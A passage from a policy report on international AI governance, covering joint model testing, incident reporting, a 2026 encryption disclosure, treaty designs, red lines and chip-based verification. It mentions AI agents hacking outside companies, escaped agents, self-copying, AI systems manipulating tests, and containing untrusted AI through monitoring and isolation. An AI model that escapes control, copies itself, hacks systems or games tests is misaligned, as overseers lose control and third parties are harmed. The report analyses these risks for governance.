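Step-by-step prompting is an example of the last row. To find out the most a model can do, testers try to bring out its best performance, and researchers discovered that models solved many more problems when told to "think step by step". This helped with testing, but developers could also put the same instruction straight into their products, and some now do. A state that shared its best testing methods with a rival might also be helping the rival improve its models.

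Rival states could compare tests for bias or false statements without revealing much, and they could work together on the general theory of testing. But these are seldom the tests that matter most for preventing a catastrophe. The most important tests measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank, and they depend on knowledge of weapons and defences that governments won't share.

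The assessment relies on reasoning, not on a record of what went wrong in past collaborations. Bucknall and colleagues also weighed only the dangers and left the question of which projects would do the most good for later work. Still, their ranking is a useful guide to where to begin. There is also a precedent for rival states sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and American engineers could explain the early locks without explaining how the bombs worked.

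A method for stopping an AI system from copying itself could pass the same test if its inventors could describe it without describing the model. Verification research is also attractive because each side is more likely to trust a device its own engineers helped design. Developing the device openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make a backdoor harder to hide.

### Testing models together

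The AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped the word from their names, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

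The network has mostly worked on how to test AI models. In one exercise led by Singapore, institutes from nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to elicit five kinds of bad behaviour, such as helping with a violent crime or breaching someone's privacy. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke each language then checked the grades.

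How well the safeguards worked varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader was more reliable in some cases than in others. A developer that tests only in English could therefore release a model whose safeguards fail in Telugu, and a government that relies on automated grading might not notice. A single institute would have struggled to find this out, because few have staff who can judge answers in ten languages. The exercise gave rivals little they could use, since anyone could download the models.

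Testing an unreleased model requires more trust, and countries have done it in pairs. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. The Americans gave it 40 publicly available hacking challenges, and it solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved three cryptographic puzzles that none of the other models had solved. These puzzles were exercises for students and hobbyists, much easier than breaking the encryption that protects banks.

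France and Germany have also agreed that their institutes will work together, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. Germany's institute is new. To work on the most advanced systems, both institutes will need cooperation from American firms or help from the American government.

The main limit on joint testing is that testers depend on companies for access. Unless the law sets the terms, a company decides which models the testers see and for how long. The testers can report a danger but can't stop a release. Joint testing is most useful for helping institutes learn from one another and agree on methods that a regulator might one day need.

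### Reporting accidents and near misses

Before countries can exchange reports, they need to agree on what to report. The OECD published definitions in 2024. An AI *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property, a violation of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The distinction allows a country to record a near miss without classifying it as an incident.

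In 2025 the OECD introduced a common format for reporting AI incidents, with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. Its own AI incident monitor finds cases by scanning the news. Bucknall and colleagues point out that databases built this way miss incidents that never become public, which may be the ones regulators could learn most from.

Under the Hiroshima reporting system, every participating company answers the same questions, which makes companies easier to compare, but the answers describe policies, not accidents. A company could truthfully report an excellent procedure for handling escaped agents without mentioning that one had escaped. Incidents also can't be reported until someone notices them, as the German wiki affair showed.

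Computer security offers a precedent for Mathias Cormann's proposed international alert centre. In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a graduate student disabled thousands of machines on the early internet, and administrators had no reliable way to tell one another how to stop it. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Other countries set up their own teams, and in 1990 the teams formed an association called FIRST. Its members now exchange warnings across most of the world without a treaty.

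These teams have a strong reason to cooperate, because each usually needs the others' help to protect its own networks. The record of the nuclear conventions suggests that a centre for AI would receive more reports if it also offered help.

It would also need rules about secrecy. A computer security team normally tells the maker of a faulty product first, gives it time to fix the fault, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. This works when one company can fix the fault, but no single company could fix the one involved in the events of late 2026.

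### The encryption warning of December 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) explains in detail a serious attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the researchers could explain their methods without putting anyone's data at risk.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed the later discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand a future quantum computer, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the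 public.

The news spread outwards from the companies in stages.

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI | AI was progressing unexpectedly fast at the mathematics that could help to break encryption |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | There was a new and valid discovery, which the US reported through classified channels |
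| 2 December | The public | American AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption in use |
| By 4 December | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Details from a private briefing, which its chief executive mentioned on social media |
| 5 December | The public | The companies were Anthropic and OpenAI |

The first row comes from an Axios report, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*. Google took part in the talks to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

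On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and eight technology companies backed the advice. These messages were hard to reconcile. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. On 5 December the companies and the White House coordinated their statements to avoid further confusion.

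Nobody has officially named the vulnerable algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who know are sworn to secrecy while everyone else works from scraps of information. He notes that one respected programmer inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption. The guess is unconfirmed, but it shows why such warnings are difficult, since attackers can use advice about which algorithms to replace to choose their targets.

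The case supports sharing in one respect, because the remedy was already public and the American government could tell the whole world what to do without explaining the attack. A bank in Brazil or China can adopt the new standards as easily as one in New York. States could handle other dangerous discoveries the same way when there is a defence that doesn't reveal the attack.

In other respects, the handling of the discovery shows how far governments are from an international warning system. People everywhere depend on the same encryption, but the only foreign government known to have received a private warning is one of America's closest intelligence partners. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that when journalists asked British officials who had made the discovery, the officials said that was a question for the NSA.

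Other governments have to take that agency's word, even though its work includes breaking foreign codes. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had been exploiting them, though he has no evidence that it did. British confirmation helps a little. A neutral scientific body with access to the details would help much more, but every intelligence service would then want those details.

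Governments that share a warning may still respond at different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the conversion of their own systems to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but insisted that meeting it was not optional.

The discovery also illustrates why Bucknall and colleagues rank model tests among the harder things to share. In checking what their models could do, the researchers produced the beginnings of an attack. Nobody had come to harm, so under the OECD's definitions this would count as a hazard at most, and a centre that collected only incidents would have missed it.

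Constantin writes that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, but China may not need to. On 30 November, researchers at universities in Finland and China reported that Chinese AI models had helped them find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies designed to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). These were not the flaws Anthropic and OpenAI had found. But if researchers elsewhere can make such discoveries with their own models, secrecy only delays the spread of this knowledge, and the delay helps only people who know they need to replace their encryption.

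## What would a binding agreement have to contain?

No treaty obliged Anthropic, OpenAI or the American government to warn anyone about the weaknesses in the world's encryption, so they decided among themselves whom to tell. A binding agreement on AI safety would turn some choices of this kind into duties. Its drafters would have to settle:

- what the agreement forbids or limits
- which states and companies it binds
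- who interprets the rules and changes them
- what members gain by joining
- what happens to states that refuse to join, or that join and cheat

One bad answer can be enough to sink the rest, as the dispute over who would disarm first helped to sink the Baruch Plan.

### Red lines and the burden of proof

In his 2024 talk, Russell gave three examples of red lines for AI systems: copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computer systems, and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. He wanted red lines to be clearly defined, ideally so clearly that a machine could detect violations. He also wanted them to be politically defensible, because he expected the companies to spend billions of dollars on lobbying and publicity against them.

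All three examples are easy to defend in public, since no company would want to argue for AI that helps terrorists. They differ more in how easy they are to define and detect. A data centre operator can log when a model's parameters move, so copying is fairly easy to spot there. Breaking into a computer is harder to define because companies pay security testers to do it, so the rule would have to depend on the owner's consent. Advice on biological weapons is the most difficult, because the same answer might help someone develop a vaccine, and the system can't be sure who is asking.

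Agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside companies in 2026, so a treaty with Russell's red lines would already have been violated. The response would depend on who had the burden of proof. If regulators had to show that a system crosses a line, the treaty would mostly punish developers after a violation. Russell puts the burden on developers, which would stop the release of frontier models until someone found a way to show that they wouldn't cross a line. Unless the treaty specified who had the burden, two governments could sign the same list of red lines and still disagree about whether anyone may build the next model.

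### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and to enforce the prohibitions. Russell, whose research centre CHAI was one of the three organisers, said that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must "act decisively to ensure it is not the last". According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed. They included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

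By 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks to go, governments had not reached such an agreement.

The campaign cites international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents, but UN talks on a cloning treaty failed. The talks began in 2001 with the aim of banning the cloning of people to produce babies, a practice almost every government opposed. They failed because some governments insisted on banning cloning for medical research as well. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, and 34 states voted against it. Talks on AI could fail in the same way if governments that want to prohibit superintelligence refuse to sign anything narrower.

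### Four designs

Developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. More comprehensive proposals would therefore also limit things officials can see earlier, such as the supply of advanced chips or the amount of computing power used in training.

Belfield proposed four institutions in 2024, each building on the one before. National regulators would require notice of the largest training runs, and later a risk assessment and approval before a run could begin. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and help share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would keep advanced chips from states that did not join. Finally, the United States and its allies would merge their frontier work into a single public-private partnership.

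Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a much stricter draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks developers are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Their agreement would ban training runs a quarter the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, along with research towards superintelligence. The ban could last for decades. They published the proposal in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, the association Russell leads, though publication there does not mean he endorses it.

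The same month, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a fictional history of the next 14 years that it offers as a recommendation. The group calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence "slowly and safely" and reach it around 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

The most recent design comes from two legal scholars, Martin and Kelly (2026). In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain both the development and the release of frontier systems in ways that allow reporting and independent audits. Belfield would also regulate both training and release, but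 he begins with national regulation and America's allies rather than with the two rivals.

The three more detailed designs compare as follows.

| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Frontier training and release without a regulator's approval | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | AI above a ceiling that rises over time |
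| Whom it binds | States that want advanced chips | The US and China first, then as many states as possible | The US and China first, then other states |
| Who decides | National regulators, with an international agency monitoring them | A council of the US and China, which may add members | Mainly Washington and Beijing, by bargaining |
| What members gain | Advanced chips and shared benefits | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth |
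| What refusers or cheats face | Loss of access to chips | Export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects | Destruction of their computing power |

### Stopping or slowing down

Scher and colleagues would lift their ban only when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Russell has similar conditions for allowing AGI. He wants scientists to be convinced and the public to accept it. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

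The AI Futures Project thinks that going too slowly is also dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the project's plan, gives several reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Treaties break down, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did within about two years. A state might hide a small share of its chips and gain a decisive advantage after a decade or more of secret work. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous system. The plan therefore lets AI progress until it is about as capable as the most brilliant people, then pauses development in the mid-2030s. These systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

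This means relying on AI systems that people don't yet fully trust for help in making AI trustworthy. Scher and colleagues had already criticised AI companies for a similar idea, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or unwilling to help. The AI Futures Project answers that guards, isolation and constant monitoring can contain AI at the level of a human genius, though not superintelligence.

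The choice depends on how long rivals would keep an agreement and how long researchers would need to solve alignment, both of which are unknown. If the agreement lasted 15 years and the research took 30, neither design would work. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that a long shutdown, which the document includes as an alternative, "might even be better".

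The two groups disagree more about research. Scher and colleagues would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in just over four years. A developer could then match the ability of a system just large enough to be banned under the draft agreement, using so little computing power that it would not need permission.

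The AI Futures Project proposes publishing all AI research, though not the finished models. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main mechanism for deciding the rules, because each country could see what the other was trying and object. The plan also includes attempts to slow the discovery of better algorithms. A critic in the online discussion pointed out that if someone discovered a far more efficient one anyway, publication would make it available to everyone. A co-author of the plan replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant objected that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about the discovery, each could use it in secret. A ban on research would make the discovery less likely but would also leave fewer people able to notice if a government broke the ban.

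### Who would settle disputes?

Belfield's agency would be a permanent body, like the IAEA. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because rules become harder to change with each government that must consent. They would start with the United States and China, whose participation they consider essential to any agreement, and might later add states with particular influence over AI development. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numerical limits as best guesses and suggests settling them outside the treaty, much as ICAO does with its annexes.

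*AI 2040* leaves serious disputes to national leaders. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American experts want a ban, because a safety test before release would be weak evidence about a system that changes afterwards. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten, and China accepts a ban on condition that the United States does the same.

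An essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is only half an agreement because it has no procedure for settling disputes. Governments sign agreements partly to narrow what they can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. The essay asks whether the plan is instead "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present.

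The objection is a good one, but a voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. Two members can always tie, and neither superpower is likely to let a third country decide. The drafters could instead specify what happens while the two disagree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, permitted training could use only approved methods, so a new method would remain forbidden until the members accepted it. In *AI 2040*, the Chinese company can continue until the Americans get their way. The rule in Scher's draft would delay some harmless work, but a government that wanted to use a new method would gain nothing by prolonging the talks.

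### One shared project or several?

Lilienthal's idea of a single authority for all dangerous work also appears in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which calls it an international monopoly. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than an agreement that let rival projects continue, but it might reduce national sovereignty. The paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It concludes that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a system of verified limits or a non-proliferation regime would be most feasible.

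Belfield's partnership would be a monopoly within one alliance. He thinks it could be more secure, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single states. But he would seek agreements with adversaries last, after the allies have merged their other projects into the partnership. By then China would have seen its rivals pool their computing power and control the supply of chips. It could reasonably conclude that they were trying to win, and respond by speeding up its own work.

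Other countries might want a project of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of middle powers (it calls them "bridge powers") could build frontier models and must do so to protect its members' sovereignty and security. The EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the partners would first have to build much more. A successful project would give them something to bargain with, but it would also add another frontier developer that the coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would have to absorb or shut down.

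The AI Futures Project goes furthest in the opposite direction and would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, in the hope of preventing any one company or country from dominating. A single project is easier to guard and to switch off, but also easier for a small group to take over. Designers of an agreement will therefore tend to want fewer projects if they worry more about accidents than about tyranny.

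### Limits that wait for warning signs

Governments that can't agree on how dangerous AI is today might still agree on what evidence would change their minds. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they list warning signs in advance and specify which kinds of development would then slow or pause. Her examples include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own
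- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing

The scientists Russell works with in IDAIS had asked for similar "tripwires" in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and also recommends a conditional treaty. The treaty would pause development when AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

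An agreement whose limits apply only if evidence of danger appears should be easier to sign than a ban. A government that doubts the danger can expect the limits never to apply, while one that fears it gets a commitment before an emergency. This approach also answers part of the case for waiting, because states would negotiate now without accepting immediate restrictions.

The difficulty then is deciding whether a sign has appeared. The leading country would probably reach it first and have the most to lose by admitting it. If national institutes made the judgement, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, each would face pressure from its own government. Numerical signs would leave less room for argument, but companies would have to supply many of the numbers about themselves. The signs would also have to appear early, because a pause that begins when AI is already doing most AI research might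 leave little time to agree on the next step.

### Rewards and penalties

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, so she wants to make cheating detectable and costly enough that governments choose to comply. Simple arithmetic shows how the two work together. Suppose a state would gain *G* from a successful secret project, other members have a chance *d* of catching it in time, and the state would lose *F* if they did. Cheating doesn't pay if:

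*d* × *F* > (1 − *d*) × *G*

If the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must be larger than the gain. If it is nine in ten, the penalty need only exceed a ninth of the gain. Better detection can therefore make up for weaker sanctions. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance will value the gain, *G*, so highly that no trade sanction could match it, and other members would have to stop its project before it succeeded. For a government that expects to lose control of the result, *G* is negative, and no threat is needed to deter it. Martin and Kelly's claim that restraint is rational is easiest to accept in that case.

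Designers offer benefits partly because withdrawing them also works as a penalty. The main benefit Belfield proposes is access to advanced chips, which would matter to most countries but less to China as its own chip industry improves. In the AI Futures Project's plan, other states would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. In return, they would follow rules they had hardly any say in, an arrangement Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observer status. A ban on superintelligence would leave fewer benefits to share. In his 2024 talk, Russell suggested that some could survive even a shutdown of riskier AI, through "formal oracles", systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He expected these to be reasonably easy to prove safe and still of enormous economic value.

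For states that refuse to join, Scher and colleagues start with export controls on chips and the equipment for making them, then add diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those fail, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, wording broad enough to include sabotage or military force. A milder precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, where Wagman chaired a risk group. It publishes a list of high-risk countries, and banks elsewhere become more careful about doing business in them. That hurts a small country that depends on foreign banks far more than it would hurt the United States or China.

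The AI Futures Project relies on a threat between equals that it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each superpower could destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its author's later replies point to a serious weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the evidence that a rival was about to build superintelligence might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government whose economy depended less on AI might also carry out the threat for commercial or military advantage. Either superpower would therefore have strong reasons to refuse the arrangement.

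Russell has suggested enforcing the rules without punishing anyone, by making chips that run software only if it comes with a mathematical proof of safety that the chip can check. Such proof-carrying code dates from the 1990s and needs no central authority. Approved software might also be designed not to run on chips that don't check, which would give users a reason to switch. But nobody can yet write such a proof for a frontier model, and the method would do little to stop a state that makes its own chips and software.

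### Could the agreement itself concentrate power?

An agency able to find every secret AI project would know where the world's advanced chips are, what companies do with them and who the leading researchers are. A government that controlled the agency could use that knowledge against dissidents or commercial rivals. If a permanent council of only the United States and China also decided when the ban ended, the two countries could keep everyone else out indefinitely and justify it on safety grounds.

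Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the infrastructure, the monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. They say a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, openness and control by several countries would limit abuse.

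This reply will persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but for anyone who expects it in 2050 or later, surveillance would begin decades before the danger it was meant to prevent. Control by several countries is also hard to reconcile with a council that starts with two. But a halt would reduce the advantage of today's leaders, since laggards could catch up to the limit, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. The agreement would therefore entrench the two powers more firmly as rule-makers than as developers.

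The AI Futures Project's main protections are the larger number of companies and the publication of research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that these don't protect privacy well enough. Inspectors could read what passes through the data centres. The plan allows some AI services that keep no record of what users type, but it caps them at the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip. The cap on other services is a million times higher. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if services that keep no record had a much larger share of the computing power, and that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative except a long shutdown.

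Another participant in that exchange raised the more basic difficulty that governments able to carry out a plan with protections for everyone else could also carry it out without them, which would suit those governments better. Each government would check that the other was keeping to the limits on computing power, because its own security depended on them, but would not have the same reason to check that the other was respecting privacy.

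The risk also differs between the two countries. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan ignores how AI could strengthen China's Party-state at home. He also warns that an American president could not impose such a plan alone, because Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear claims from the owners of laboratories and data centres. These obstacles to signing an agreement would also protect Americans from its abuse, while Chinese citizens have no comparable protection.

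An expiry date would give states outside the council some leverage, because the leaders would have to win their consent again. But it would also free every party to resume the race on that date. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide on its future. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to bargain with the five members that had them.

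## How could states check that others comply?

Penalties deter cheating only if the other parties have a good chance of catching it. Most proposals for an AI agreement try to raise that chance by tracking the chips that train AI models, because chips are much easier to track than software. Russell argued in the January 2026 session summarised by Stellar Moments that making advanced chips takes tens of thousands of engineers and equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

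Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest circuits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories worldwide produce the processors, so inspectors could count what leaves them. China's growing chip industry will add more producers.

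The chips also use a lot of electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

### Registers and sales records

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared site. It would give an international body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to request approval two weeks before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could falsely report working chips as broken to get them off the register.

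A register contains only what owners declare, so inspectors would compare it with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Even a secret military project probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier at some point. The records show how much computing power each owner has, which is commercially sensitive, but not what they compute with it. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records instead of reading them all.

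Governments could start on this now. The biggest gap is smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 chips would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16.

### Satellites and electricity

A data centre with more than 10,000 H100 chips usually has a large building and an electrical substation, and it gives off a lot of heat. Satellites can detect all of this while revealing almost nothing about the work inside. Burying the power lines would do little to hide the site, because satellites would detect the digging. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit smelters to check that none has become a data centre.

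States already have satellites, but these work well only for finding large sites. Scher and colleagues consider them unreliable for finding a site with 1,000 H100s, which could reach the draft's limit for training a new model, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in 12 days. A site with 100 chips would need about four months and use only as much power as a hundred homes. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over trying to spot secret data centres.

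### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and confirm that machines are switched off, much as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections could begin immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet.

Inspections risk exposing commercial and military secrets, because foreign officials would enter the buildings where they are kept. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site. Sensitive sites could have fewer visits and more automatic instruments.

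The draft provides for challenge inspections of sites that a state has not declared. A government would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the agreement's council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory.

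That is a serious flaw, though drafters could fix it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, does the opposite and lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing.

### Records of what the chips compute

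A count of chips can't show whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To show the difference, a data centre could log every job, and a verifier could re-run a random sample on other chips and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

*Chance of detection* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

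If 1% of the log's entries are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. This works only if repeating an honest job reliably gives matching results. The operator must also show that any chip time missing from the log is too short for a forbidden training run.

Re-running a job exposes more secrets than any other check, because the verifier's computer needs the code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". The method is at the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a trial system on a single rack of Nvidia chips, with devices that tap the network traffic.

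Slower cables could help inspectors prevent large training runs without exposing any code. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas chips running a finished model mostly send and receive text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The group could still run models for customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment. The restriction will become less effective as developers get better at training over slow connections.

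Neither method shows what a finished model is being used for. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. But AI now writes most of the leading developers' new code, so an agreement signed today might have to cover the use of models as well as their training. Scher and colleagues expect that covering use would require more invasive checks.

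### Features built into chips

Servers around the world could locate a chip by sending it messages and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that whatever sent it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Other governments would learn roughly where the chip is but nothing about what it is computing. However, the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and an owner who extracted the key could have another device answer in its place. Scher warns that existing chips are not secure enough when the owner is a state with time and a good laboratory.

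A more ambitious design would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job, so inspectors would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the memory. It would also control which other chips the AI chip could contact, and would destroy the AI chip if someone opened the casing. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

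Some Nvidia chips already have a sealed area that can run only code both sides have approved. One state could use it to test another's model without seeing the parameters, and to confirm that the model it tested is the one in use. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending this protection to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. Many of the parts exist, but according to the talk, governments can't write them into an agreement until someone sets precise standards.

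### Protected whistleblowers

An engineer who helps hide a data centre can report it, whatever its size. Researchers can report forbidden research even if it needs no unusual hardware. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, confidentiality contracts would not bind informants, governments could not retaliate against them or their families, and member states would offer them asylum. The nuclear safeguards system has no such explicit protections.

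People can already report violations without any new technology. But no government can count on an informant coming forward, and an informant may disclose military or commercial secrets along with the violation. Informants are also least protected when the violator is their own government, because it may arrest them before they can reach another country. Scher and colleagues considered financial rewards but noted that governments might see these as paying their citizens to defect.

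Informants matter most for the ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban and argues that chip controls would not be enough without a research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers. Perhaps only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview many of them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A few people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers could still escape notice. Scher calls checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

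### Sixteen chips and five years

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and under the draft anyone could keep that many without monitoring. Each can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the draft uses as its standard. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their maximum speed, the time needed to reach the training limit is:

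*Speed* = 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second

*Time* = 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 158 million seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the speed. Either way, other states would have some time to find the cluster.

That time shrinks as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the same 16 chips could take much less time to train a model as capable as one trained at today's limit.

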